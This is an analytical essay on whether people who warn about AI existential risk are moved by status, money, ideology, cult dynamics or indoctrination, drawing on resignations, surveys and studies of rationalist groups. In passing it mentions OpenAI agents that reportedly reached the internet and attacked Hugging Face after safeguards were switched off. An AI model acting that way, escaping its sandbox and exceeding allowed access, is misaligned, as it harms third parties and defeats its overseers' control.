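Coxon's resignation cost him money, so a critic who doubts his motives has to look for some other reward, such as attention. Critics often say that people warn about AI for status, but they mean at least three things. One is prestige-seeking, where people warn because it makes them look important, whether or not they believe what they say. Another is social reward, where people do believe it, but came to believe it because their friends and colleagues admire those who do. A third is status anxiety, where people fear AI because their standing depends on being clever and a cleverer machine would threaten it.

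These explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Prestige-seeking | People sound more alarmed in public than in private. They warn when it brings attention and stop when it costs too much. |
| Social reward | People say the same things in public and in private. Their views follow those of their circle and change if they join a different one. |
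| Status anxiety | People who are proudest of their intelligence worry most, and they worry more once a machine beats them at their own work. |

### Ideology and money

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres, a philosopher, traced the effort to build AGI to a group of movements they called TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres group the movements together because their members, histories and hopes overlap.

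They argue that the values behind these movements come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. They say these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an introduction to the paper, Gebru's institute DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal and mocks executives who promise utopia for seven trillion dollars.

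Rich sympathisers have funded both AI companies and the groups that warn about them. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and has also given money to organisations that work on existential risk. Someone in these circles can both build AI and warn about it, and can take the flattering view that both help decide humanity's future.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want to ban it, so belonging to the bundle cannot explain why someone is alarmed. Gebru and Torres could reply that both groups exaggerate AGI's power. That may be true, but it would explain why people take AGI seriously, not why they fear it. Even if Gebru and Torres are right that these ideas descend from eugenics, that has no bearing on whether companies can control their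 AI agents. Their argument about money is stronger, because funders help decide which jobs exist and which ideas get attention.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, since people can test such systems for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares, who come from the movements Gebru and Torres attack, also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

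### The myth of genius

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger spoke in good faith. Three weeks later, in Prospect, he suggested how belief in the flattering myth of brilliant men could lead to such alarm. These men imply, he wrote, that AI is dangerous precisely because it is the product of their "special genius".

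Ball also worries about how other people respond to this myth. Sanders told the BBC programme Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when experts give such warnings. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, and that Hinton's Nobel Prize lends weight to claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Ball thinks that talk of a machine that has "gone rogue" hides the company's responsibility.

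Ball is right that people defer too easily to AI researchers on subjects outside their expertise. But if the researchers' views came from a belief in their own genius, that belief should make them confident they can control what they build at least as often as it makes them afraid. Ball might accept this, since he says the industry's boosters and doomers are less distinct than they look. In that case, the myth of their genius explains why people in the industry make grand claims, but not why some of those claims are warnings. AI safety researchers also stress that nobody fully understands how trained models work, which is hard to explain as boasting.

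### Status anxiety on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) records the argument that status anxiety lies behind fear of AI. To find where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree, the researchers studied what guests had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. They first released the study in December 2025, and a later version covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

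The researchers used AI language models to pick out each guest's statements about the effects of AI and break each argument into a conclusion and its premises. The premises included factual claims, causal claims, forecasts, definitions and value judgments. The models also added unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version. When two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments, they found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

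The team then formed 9,182 pairs by matching every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person. The conclusions conflicted in 7,526 pairs, and the team used the models to look for the basic disagreements that led to the others. About two-thirds of these basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Only 11 per cent concerned values.

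Finally, the models grouped the arguments by their causal story. On existential risk, there were 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones. In one optimistic story, prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, and AI threatens their status and identity, so they try to suppress it and call it a danger to humanity. This story appeared in one argument by one speaker, while ten speakers argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

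People who fear AI make a similar charge against those who dismiss the danger. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, partly because researchers find the risks too unsettling to face. Speakers in these interviews questioned the psychology of people who dismiss the danger more often than they attributed warnings to status anxiety. But guests on a friendly podcast may be more polite about their opponents than people are on social media, so the counts do not measure how common either charge is in general.

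The study also cannot show whether the status-anxiety argument is true. Truong and colleagues compared what people said and did not ask why they believed it, and their method does not require speakers to be sincere. The study does show that most of the optimists and pessimists gave reasons that others can examine without guessing at anyone's motives.

Other evidence counts against status anxiety as an explanation for concern about AI. When Pew surveyed AI experts in 2024, 63 per cent of the men and only 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If status anxiety mainly affected men and explained the concern, we would expect the men to be gloomier than the women. The question was not about extinction, so this is only an indirect test.

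Some chess and Go players have lost to machines at the games that made them famous. Garry Kasparov lost a chess match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and later wrote an optimistic book about working with intelligent machines. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019 and said that AI could not be defeated. The machines clearly affected Lee's sense of his standing, but neither man became known for predicting human extinction.

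Threatened pride could lead people to dismiss AI just as easily as to fear it. Someone whose identity rests on being clever may find it comforting to think that a chatbot only imitates intelligence. Because status anxiety predicts both alarm and dismissal, it does little to explain either.

### When the view was unpopular

If people warn about AI for prestige, we would expect them to have started when warnings brought prestige. A guest on The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* traces today's ideas about AGI and its risks to the Extropians, a little-known group of futurists in the 1980s who were extremely optimistic about technology. Yudkowsky discussed these ideas with them as a teenager, and in 2000, to bring about superintelligence sooner, he founded the organisation that became MIRI. He decided only later that superintelligence might kill everyone, so he came to fear it among people who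 admired the opposite view.

Leading AI researchers did not welcome warnings about AI. In 2009 a panel convened by Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main association, reported that its members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" and of large-scale loss of control. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

At about that time, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent some months among Bostrom's followers for his book *To Be a Machine*. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls them as a small but vocal group who believed AI would probably wipe out humanity without very specific safeguards. He did not believe them, and thought their rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to "a kind of madness". He now describes their ideas as no longer remotely fringe.

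Warning about superintelligence was a poor way to win general admiration in 2005. This is strong evidence that the concern didn't begin with people seeking prestige. It is weaker evidence against social reward as a motive, because a small group can admire its members more when outsiders laugh at them.

People who join now can expect much more, because the field has large funders and AI companies pay safety researchers well. Yudkowsky has become famous enough that Altman thinks he deserves a Nobel Prize, as Farrell (2026) notes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. Altman made the suggestion in 2023 because Yudkowsky had interested so many people in building AGI, although Yudkowsky himself wants to stop it.

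Some newcomers are probably drawn by money, jobs and fame. But AI also improved a great deal in the same years, so we would expect more people to worry about it even if they gained nothing by worrying. Comparing people with similar careers helps a little. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, yet they disagree about the danger. Hinton was 75 and already had the award when he left Google. The approval of colleagues may have influenced both men, but it cannot by itself explain why they disagree.

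Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This also counts against prestige-seeking as a motive, since people who warned about AI to gain status would sound more alarmed in public than in private. The claim rests on his account alone, though Hubinger agreed with him about what insiders believe.

### What resigners gave up

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of the shares the company has promised them, and Coxon left after four. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that he therefore lost all his Anthropic equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Mills did not report what the shares would have been worth. He still has shares in OpenAI, so someone who thinks warnings raise the value of every AI company could argue he still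 has a financial interest in giving them.

Others who resigned took different risks. Several researchers had already left AI companies, particularly Google, over safety, but Mills points out that they left after years of work, presumably when they already owned their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI then dropped the policy and he kept the shares, but his sincerity should be judged by his willingness to lose them.

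Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic while agreeing with Coxon in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. He probably risked less by saying this than he would have at most companies, because Anthropic has a reputation for caution and its own chief executive warns about AI.

### What a sacrifice proves

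Economists and biologists use costly signalling to explain when such sacrifices are informative. Anyone can say they are worried about AI, so saying it proves little. A signal is more convincing if it requires so great a sacrifice that only a sincere person would think it worth sending.

Suppose that a researcher gives up shares worth *c* by resigning and expects to gain fame worth *f*. A sincere researcher also places a value *v* on having warned people about the danger. An insincere one gains only the fame and will resign only if *f* is greater than *c*. A sincere one will resign if *f* + *v* is greater than *c*. The resignation therefore separates the two only when:

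*f* < *c* < *f* + *v*

If the shares are worth $500,000 and the fame from leaving is worth $100,000, an insincere researcher will stay. If the fame is worth $1 million, sincere and insincere researchers will both leave, so giving up the shares isn't evidence of sincerity.

Coxon's motives should be judged by the fame he could expect when he posted, even though the attention he received might well have been worth more to him than the shares. He had arranged some publicity and probably hoped for more attention than Sharma had received, but he had no good reason to expect a worldwide sensation. He could also have waited two months, left with the shares and still had his story to tell. On balance, his choice is good evidence that he meant what he said.

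NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* suggested that warnings become harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to make them. The sacrifice does make it harder to suspect the whistleblower of lying, but it is not evidence that he was right, because it does not make him less likely to be mistaken.

In 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, a celebrated public health expert in Munich, drank a culture of cholera bacteria to prove that the bacteria alone could not cause the disease. He had only mild symptoms and took this as confirmation, but he was wrong. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a different bacterium to show that it could cause stomach disease. He fell ill, later research supported him, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Both men risked their health for their beliefs, so an observer could not have judged from their courage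 which of them to believe.

A warning can deserve more weight if the speaker sacrificed something to give it. The sacrifice makes it more likely that the speaker believes the warning, so listeners have less reason to discount it for self-interest. It is still one person's judgement, and deserves only as much weight as that person's knowledge and reasons support.

### The rewards of scepticism

People who dismiss the existential threat from AI can also win audiences. *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (Ball, 2026) describes a "hair-raising fever dream" of utopian thinking behind AI. It was Ball's third magazine article on the subject in less than three months. Farrell praises Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a critical book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future. O'Connell is known as a commentator partly for a sceptical book about the same people. He discloses that Anthropic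 owes him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors.

Critics can gain official posts as well. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist in Sweden, has advised the European Commission, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum. According to The Nation's *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, she argues in her latest book that AI will never fully replace "uniquely human traits", however advanced it becomes. Readers may like this conclusion because it protects their self-worth, but that does not make it false.

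Social rewards probably influence sceptics too. In some university departments and magazines, people look gullible if they take extinction seriously and intelligent if they see through Silicon Valley's stories. A young academic there has as much reason to adopt the local view as a young researcher in San Francisco does.

Some critics have also suffered for what they said. Gebru lost her job as a leader of Google's AI ethics team in 2020, in a dispute over a paper she wrote with Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Either way, the episode is good evidence that she was sincere, but like Coxon's loss of his shares, it doesn't prove that the views behind it were correct.

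In one respect, dismissing the idea that AI will cause human extinction is better for a person's lasting reputation than predicting it, because nobody would survive to credit a correct prediction or blame a mistaken dismissal. If AI never kills everyone, those who predicted it may look foolish and those who dismissed it will look wise. Warnings can still bring more attention in the short run, as Coxon's did.

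## Religion, cult and indoctrination

Friends, colleagues and audiences can unintentionally influence what people believe about AI, but some critics suspect more deliberate influence and describe it in religious terms. Townhall reported that on 16 September 2026 Sankar told Fox News that effective altruism was "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" and that its ideology had taken over the minds of AI researchers.

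Sankar was making three charges at once. Calling a view a religion is a claim about what people believe, calling a group a cult is a claim about how it treats its members, and calling a belief indoctrination is a claim about how people acquired it and whether evidence could still change their minds. One charge can be true when the others are false. Quakers have a religion but don't run a cult, and a school can indoctrinate children with facts.

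The people who make these charges have little else in common. Torres opposes the race to build AGI, while Sankar's company sells AI software. Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult", and AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes the New York Post's phrase "wacky cult". *Investigation*, in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, says effective altruists have built "a system designed to indoctrinate". Ball says the general public has been "groomed for years", and he blames the AI industry.

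In October Sankar told CBS that Americans would be right to panic if a technically informed person told them AI had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity. But he thought Coxon was offering a "theological critique" from a "millenarian doomsday cult" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Millenarian movements expect a sudden and total transformation of the world.

Some of Sankar's details are doubtful. The 10 per cent figure came from Hubinger, not Coxon. Sankar also said that the vast majority of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers shared the effective altruist worldview. AI Impacts found about 20,000 recent authors worldwide to invite to its 2023 survey, so his count probably leaves out much of the field. Amodei, whom critics often cite as effective altruism's most powerful member, now distances himself from the movement, according to AFP.

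In an earlier interview with the New York Times, Palantir CTO Sankar called the AI industry's doomerism a "fund-raising shtick" and also said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’*. These explanations can apply to different people at the same company, but the more sincere any one person's faith is, the less it looks like a sales technique.

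### Religion

Scholars compared ideas about AI to religion long before the present alarm, beginning with the ideas of optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, examined popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and other writers on robotics and AI. He found four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in them. The modern writers divided the world into two opposed sides, such as mind and body, and felt out of place in the world as it was. They expected a perfect new world, which people would enter in new and better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, this meant copying human minds into machines. Geraci thought such promises brought researchers prestige and funding.

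The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence. In a 2019 article she described both existential hope and existential despair among them. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a LessWrong user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and some readers said it had distressed them. Singler compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

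In another study, Singler collected social media posts in which people said an algorithm had "blessed" them, for example with an empty row on a flight. The posts show that ordinary users outside the AI safety community also talk about AI in religious terms, sometimes as a joke.

Warnings about AI do resemble apocalyptic belief, which is some reason for caution. People already know the story of a coming end that only a few have foreseen, so they may accept a new version of it on weaker evidence than they would demand for a duller forecast. The story also gives believers an important part to play. But a true warning can resemble apocalyptic belief too. In 1945 a small group of scientists with secret knowledge of the atomic bomb warned that it could destroy civilisation unless humanity changed its ways.

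The comparison is more useful for finding places where the familiar story has replaced analysis. Sankar complains that people who warn about AI predict either extinction or utopia, and that both leave humans with no say. The first complaint is a fair criticism of some forecasts, because AI could also turn out to be merely disruptive or disappointing. But the second is wrong about most of the people he has in mind, since those who ask for treaties, safety tests or slower development must think that human choices can change the outcome.

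### What makes a group a cult

Many scholars of religion avoid the word "cult" because people mostly use it as an insult. Lifton, the psychiatrist who wrote about psychic numbing, offers a more exact test. In the 1950s he interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform" in communist China, where officials used confinement, group pressure and forced confession to change people's beliefs. In 1961 he published eight features of an environment that tries to take over people's thinking. He later added that a cult has a charismatic leader who exploits its members and whom they come to worship.

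Lifton's list describes the pressure on members but not how often it succeeds. In the 1970s many parents and newspapers believed the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called "Moonies", was brainwashing young people. The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested this for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed about a thousand people who had attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Around 90 per cent did not join, and fewer than 5 per cent were full-time members two years later.

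The workshops may have put pressure on people, but people could clearly resist it. Barker's method is useful for studying any group, because interviewing only members leaves out everyone who came once and went home.

### The rationalist fringe

A few groups with roots in the rationalist movement do fit Lifton's description. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in *Asterisk* in 2025, Ozy Brennan spoke to ten people associated with three of these groups and to others who knew the movement's early years. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, and so is close to the subject, but the account is frank.

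Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers tested ideas on each other in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours. Some came to believe in demons, and the organisation eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, and its leader, Brent Dill, used ideas from a role-playing game to direct his followers' lives. Brennan's article contains something close to each of Lifton's eight features.

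| Lifton's feature | What it means | Example from the groups Brennan describes |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Leaders limit what members hear and whom they talk to | Leverage researchers lived, worked and dated together, and teams kept their research secret from each other |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders arrange events that seem spontaneous | If one follower in four agreed with Dill about a complaint, he sent that one to talk to the person complaining |
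| Demand for purity | Members must constantly fight their own faults | People argued for ten hours over whether eating the last chip was a sign of selfishness |
| Cult of confession | Members must reveal private thoughts | In "belief reporting", Leverage researchers said what they "really" believed |
| Sacred science | The group treats its theory as the final truth | Leverage's theory was supposed to explain how the whole mind works, though researchers soon found gaps in it |
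| Loaded language | Jargon takes the place of thought | "Demons" began as a metaphor for mental processes, and some people then took it literally |
| Doctrine over person | The theory outweighs a member's own experience | Someone could leave a partner because of a belief report that reflected only passing irritation |
| Dispensing of existence | Only members fully count | Members of such groups dismissed outsiders and dissidents as ignorant or evil |

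The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around a blogger called Ziz, were far more violent. Read's *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* links them to at least six murders since 2022. Brennan's "six violent deaths" is more accurate, because two of the dead were Zizians. One died in a gun battle in Vermont that also killed a Border Patrol agent. Curtis Lind, the group's landlord in California, shot the other when members attacked him with a sword. Lind was due to be the main witness against several of them when Maximilian Snyder allegedly murdered him. Snyder had never met Ziz but had read her blog, according to Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian.

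Academics who study abusive groups often treat the members' beliefs as secondary to isolation and manipulation, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main cause. For years, the Zizians had argued for an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, in which one should always escalate when threatened. Fear of AI contributed less directly. People who expected extinction within a few years found it hard to care about ordinary work, and those who lacked the skills for AI research attached themselves to any project that promised to help. Believing that everything was at stake also made small quarrels seem enormous.

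Believing that the end is near does this harm whether or not the belief is true, and people who spread the belief should take the harm seriously.

The evidence does not support extending the label to the whole rationalist movement. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen strange groups, some of them harmless, and calls the wider community "remarkably functional". Groups that worked towards something outside themselves, such as writing papers or learning to program, mostly stayed healthy. Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a charismatic leader, has kept out of organising the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, in Brennan's account. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the movement's techniques, threw out Ziz and her friends as dangerous, according to Ingram, in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?*

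One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Nobody has compared the rates of dysfunction, so this may be wrong. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the community's history matters because people from it now ask the public to trust them on AI. That is a reasonable argument about whom to trust, but it doesn't help establish what AI can do.

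Effective altruism, Sankar's actual target, overlaps with the rationalist movement but is larger and looser. It has no leader, and global health gets much more of its money than AI does, according to the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement. The Economist called the charge of cultishness "too crude" in an editorial that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, and credited effective altruists with debating almost anything. It worried more that many of them in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. Sankar makes a stronger version of this complaint, accusing the movement of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, as Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported. Both complaints are about power and could be valid even if effective altruism is not a cult.

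### Four criteria of indoctrination

A person can be indoctrinated without ever joining a cult. Philosophers of education have proposed four ways to tell indoctrination from ordinary teaching.

- **Content:** the teacher passes on doctrines, meaning claims that nobody knows to be true, as if they were settled.
- **Method:** the teacher uses pressure, repetition or one-sided material in place of reasons.
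- **Intention:** the teacher wants pupils to believe something whatever the evidence.
- **Outcome:** the pupils end up unable or unwilling to consider reasons against what they believe.

Each of these criteria has a flaw. The content criterion leaves out teachers who drill true claims into pupils in a way that stops them from thinking. The method criterion is too broad, since small children have to learn many things before they can understand the reasons for them. The philosopher Ivan Snook defended the intention criterion in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), but it doesn't cover teachers who close pupils' minds without meaning to.

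In a 2009 handbook chapter, Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued that indoctrination is wrong because it closes people's minds, leaving them too attached to a belief to give opposing reasons a fair hearing. Rebecca Taylor added in a 2017 article that no single teacher need be responsible, because a system of authorities, such as parents, schools and churches, can close someone's mind even if each contributes only a little.

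### Campus groups, fellowships and forums

The AI safety community teaches doctrines in the philosophers' sense, since nobody knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone. The charge of indoctrination depends on whether it teaches them as settled, and its programmes vary on this. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long residency in July 2026 for nearly 60 online video makers at a rationalist conference centre in Berkeley, partly funded by MIRI. The participants lived there rent-free and had to post a video every day, on any subject, as long as it was not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The organisers plainly hoped for videos about extinction but did not require them.

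More evidence of questionable methods comes from The Harvard Salient, which reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for campus organisers with an "intuitive grasp of how to build rapport with" 18-year-olds and a sense of which ways of presenting the ideas might attract the most people. The magazine says paid organisers attend classes and try to get effective altruist material into popular courses. It interviewed the two heads of NEST, which supports student groups. One said that students choose their own programmes and that attending classes is not part of the job. The other, Matt Reardon, said that his staff also arrange speakers and recommend reading to individual students, and that he did not object to staff attending classes where they were welcome.

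An organiser who chooses readings for their power to persuade will tend to leave out good objections. *University EA groups need fixing*, by a former member of Columbia's effective altruism group, criticises poor reasoning in university groups, says retreats can be manipulative and argues that paying organisers may do harm. The author's experience as a member makes the criticism more credible, but it is based on one group and on conversations with organisers elsewhere. Some recruits also start young, through fiction. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, describes a reader who discovered Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and read it four times in her teens.

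Depending on the community for work probably influences people more than any reading list. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety groups at universities, says it has helped start more than 50 of them and offers students mentors and help with careers. Someone who owes a first job and most of their friends to one movement has a lot to lose by changing their mind. Ahmed (2023) notes in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* that even newcomers with no ties to effective altruism pass through institutions that its ideas have shaped.

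The Harvard Salient goes further and says the organisations help only students who profess "absolute fidelity" to effective altruism. But Pinker, perhaps the best-known academic sceptic about AI catastrophe, is a faculty adviser to the Harvard group. He told the magazine he knew of no ideological test for the group's fellowships, and that he would step down if he thought the group cared more about "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy. He also said the group does not consult him on its decisions, so a test could exist without his knowledge.

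Organisers clearly intend to win people over. They have described their job as "creating" effective altruists, and Reardon has written fondly of 2022, when the movement had big groups at top universities and its rise seemed unstoppable. Political and religious clubs want converts too, but wanting converts is not enough to meet Snook's criterion. Organisers would also have to want students to keep believing even if the evidence turned against the belief.

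The community's funders have sometimes paid for arguments against their own views. Besides the FTX prize, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) divided $225,000 among six essays in a 2023 contest about AI risk. Most of the winners argued that progress would be slower, or the danger smaller, than many in the community believed. One was called *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, published a long list of objections to the case for existential risk in 2022. People intent only on spreading a belief would be unlikely to fund or publish objections to it, though doing so does not show that they would give up the belief because of one.

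There is no good survey of outcomes, but several people have described changing their minds. A participant in the forum discussion *The AI people have been right a lot* had dismissed AI as a "nothingburger" and thought a forecast of AGI by 2047 absurdly early, but now thinks it was too cautious. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he had at first found the movement's focus on AI off-putting. Both moved towards the community's view, as one would expect if they were responding open-mindedly to improvements in AI, or if the group was gradually winning them over.

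People who moved the other way are better evidence that members can still change their minds. In 2019 Torres rejected a colleague's description of effective altruism as "the devil", but agreed with it a few months later. Columbia's disillusioned member published the complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the people it criticised could read it. A group that practised milieu control would be unlikely to have hosted it. Recruiters also fail often. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, Harvard's group had trouble getting students to join when it began, and its co-president admitted that the idea "seemed crazy". Most of those surveyed at Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard didn't change their estimates.

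Taylor's account best fits the remaining worry. A student might hear a one-sided introduction, go on a retreat, find a mentor and then get a job, all among people who sincerely agree with each other. None of them would have indoctrinated her, but she could still end up with little practice in hearing the other side. Brennan sees a mild form of this when effective altruists defer to more experienced members. The present evidence supports the charge of one-sided persuasion well for some campus groups, but it does not establish indoctrination, which requires closed minds, in the community as a whole.

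### From "instilled" to "false"

Even if every member of the community had acquired the fear of AI through indoctrination, inferring that the fear is unfounded would be the genetic fallacy. Many children learn by rote that the Earth goes round the Sun, which is true. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* treats the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism as absurd and expresses unease that so many people who fear AI belong to these circles, but refuses to conclude from this that AI is fine.

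Philosophers have a more careful version of the inference, which they call a debunking argument.

1. Members hold the belief because the community taught it to them.
2. The community would have taught it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that members hold it is no evidence for it, and they should give it up unless they have other reasons.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates this with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learned that their belief came only from such a pill should stop relying on that belief until they had checked a history book, but they should not conclude that Napoleon won.

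If the charge of indoctrination is right, members would warn of danger whatever the evidence, so listeners should give their warnings no weight. Listeners' estimate of the danger should then stay where it was before they heard the warnings, because the charge provides no evidence that AI is safe.

Everything then depends on the second premise. Sankar offers some support for it by saying that people were predicting this catastrophe in the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. The behaviour of language models therefore cannot have caused the original fear. But Yudkowsky, who first set out to build superintelligence, came to fear it after thinking about how such a system might behave, so his early belief was a response to an argument, whether or not that argument is any good.

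Later events can also test an early belief. The Economist credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and says many recent incidents resemble scenarios they had described on blogs years before. A community that taught its views with no regard for truth would have needed luck to predict this well. This evidence is limited, because people easily remember the scenarios that came true and forget the rest, and those who were right about the pace of progress could still be wrong about extinction.

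In individual cases, the influence of teaching is hard to separate from that of evidence. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes a student, Mukobi, who at first found the theory hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club. By 2022, advances in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him, and he founded a campus group on AI alignment. Whether the debunking argument applies to him depends on whether he would have reached the same view if AI had stalled.

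The argument also applies only to people whose belief depends on the community. Hinton and Bengio made their careers in neural networks, not effective altruism. The argument also does not weaken evidence that anyone can examine, such as the record of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Taken too far, the argument would leave people with very few beliefs. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction about meaning that those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected. He accepted it, and was fairly sure he would not have if he had studied at Harvard. Cohen found this disturbing but kept the belief, because he could weigh the arguments on each side. People who learned about AI risk from a campus group can also weigh the arguments.

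### How optimists learn their views

If it counts against a belief that someone instilled it, that also counts against confidence in AI, which many people have learned from employers, investors and the press. *Is Silicon Valley Corrupting Stanford?* (Bateman and Baker, 2026) discusses an unofficial pipeline that links Silicon Valley investors to Stanford's top students and offers those students money and access to power. Mukobi's group is on the same campus. A student who starts a company with an investor's money depends on that investor at least as much as a young safety researcher depends on a grant.

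AI optimists also have a creed. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and expect it to advance medicine and raise living standards. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen began many sentences with "We believe", listed the movement's enemies and named its "patron saints". The engineer Anthony Levandowski set up a church devoted to AI, called Way of the Future, hoping to welcome a machine god.

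Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the word "cult" for the people who promise AGI. Much of SpaceX's pitch to investors rested on the claim that the industry is close to building AGI, and she objects to betting the economy on what she considers a matter of faith. Sankar would partly agree, since he too mocks the "machine god". They differ over ordinary commercial AI. Sankar expects it to create jobs and prosperity, which is also a forecast, and his employer profits when customers believe it.

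The symmetry does not prove that alarm and optimism are equally well founded, because one group may correct its mistakes better than the other, and it is possible to compare them. Investors find out within a few years whether an AI product makes money, and safety researchers can find out within weeks whether a model breaks its rules in a test. But neither group gets such feedback about extinction in time to use it, so both can stay wrong about it for a long time without noticing.
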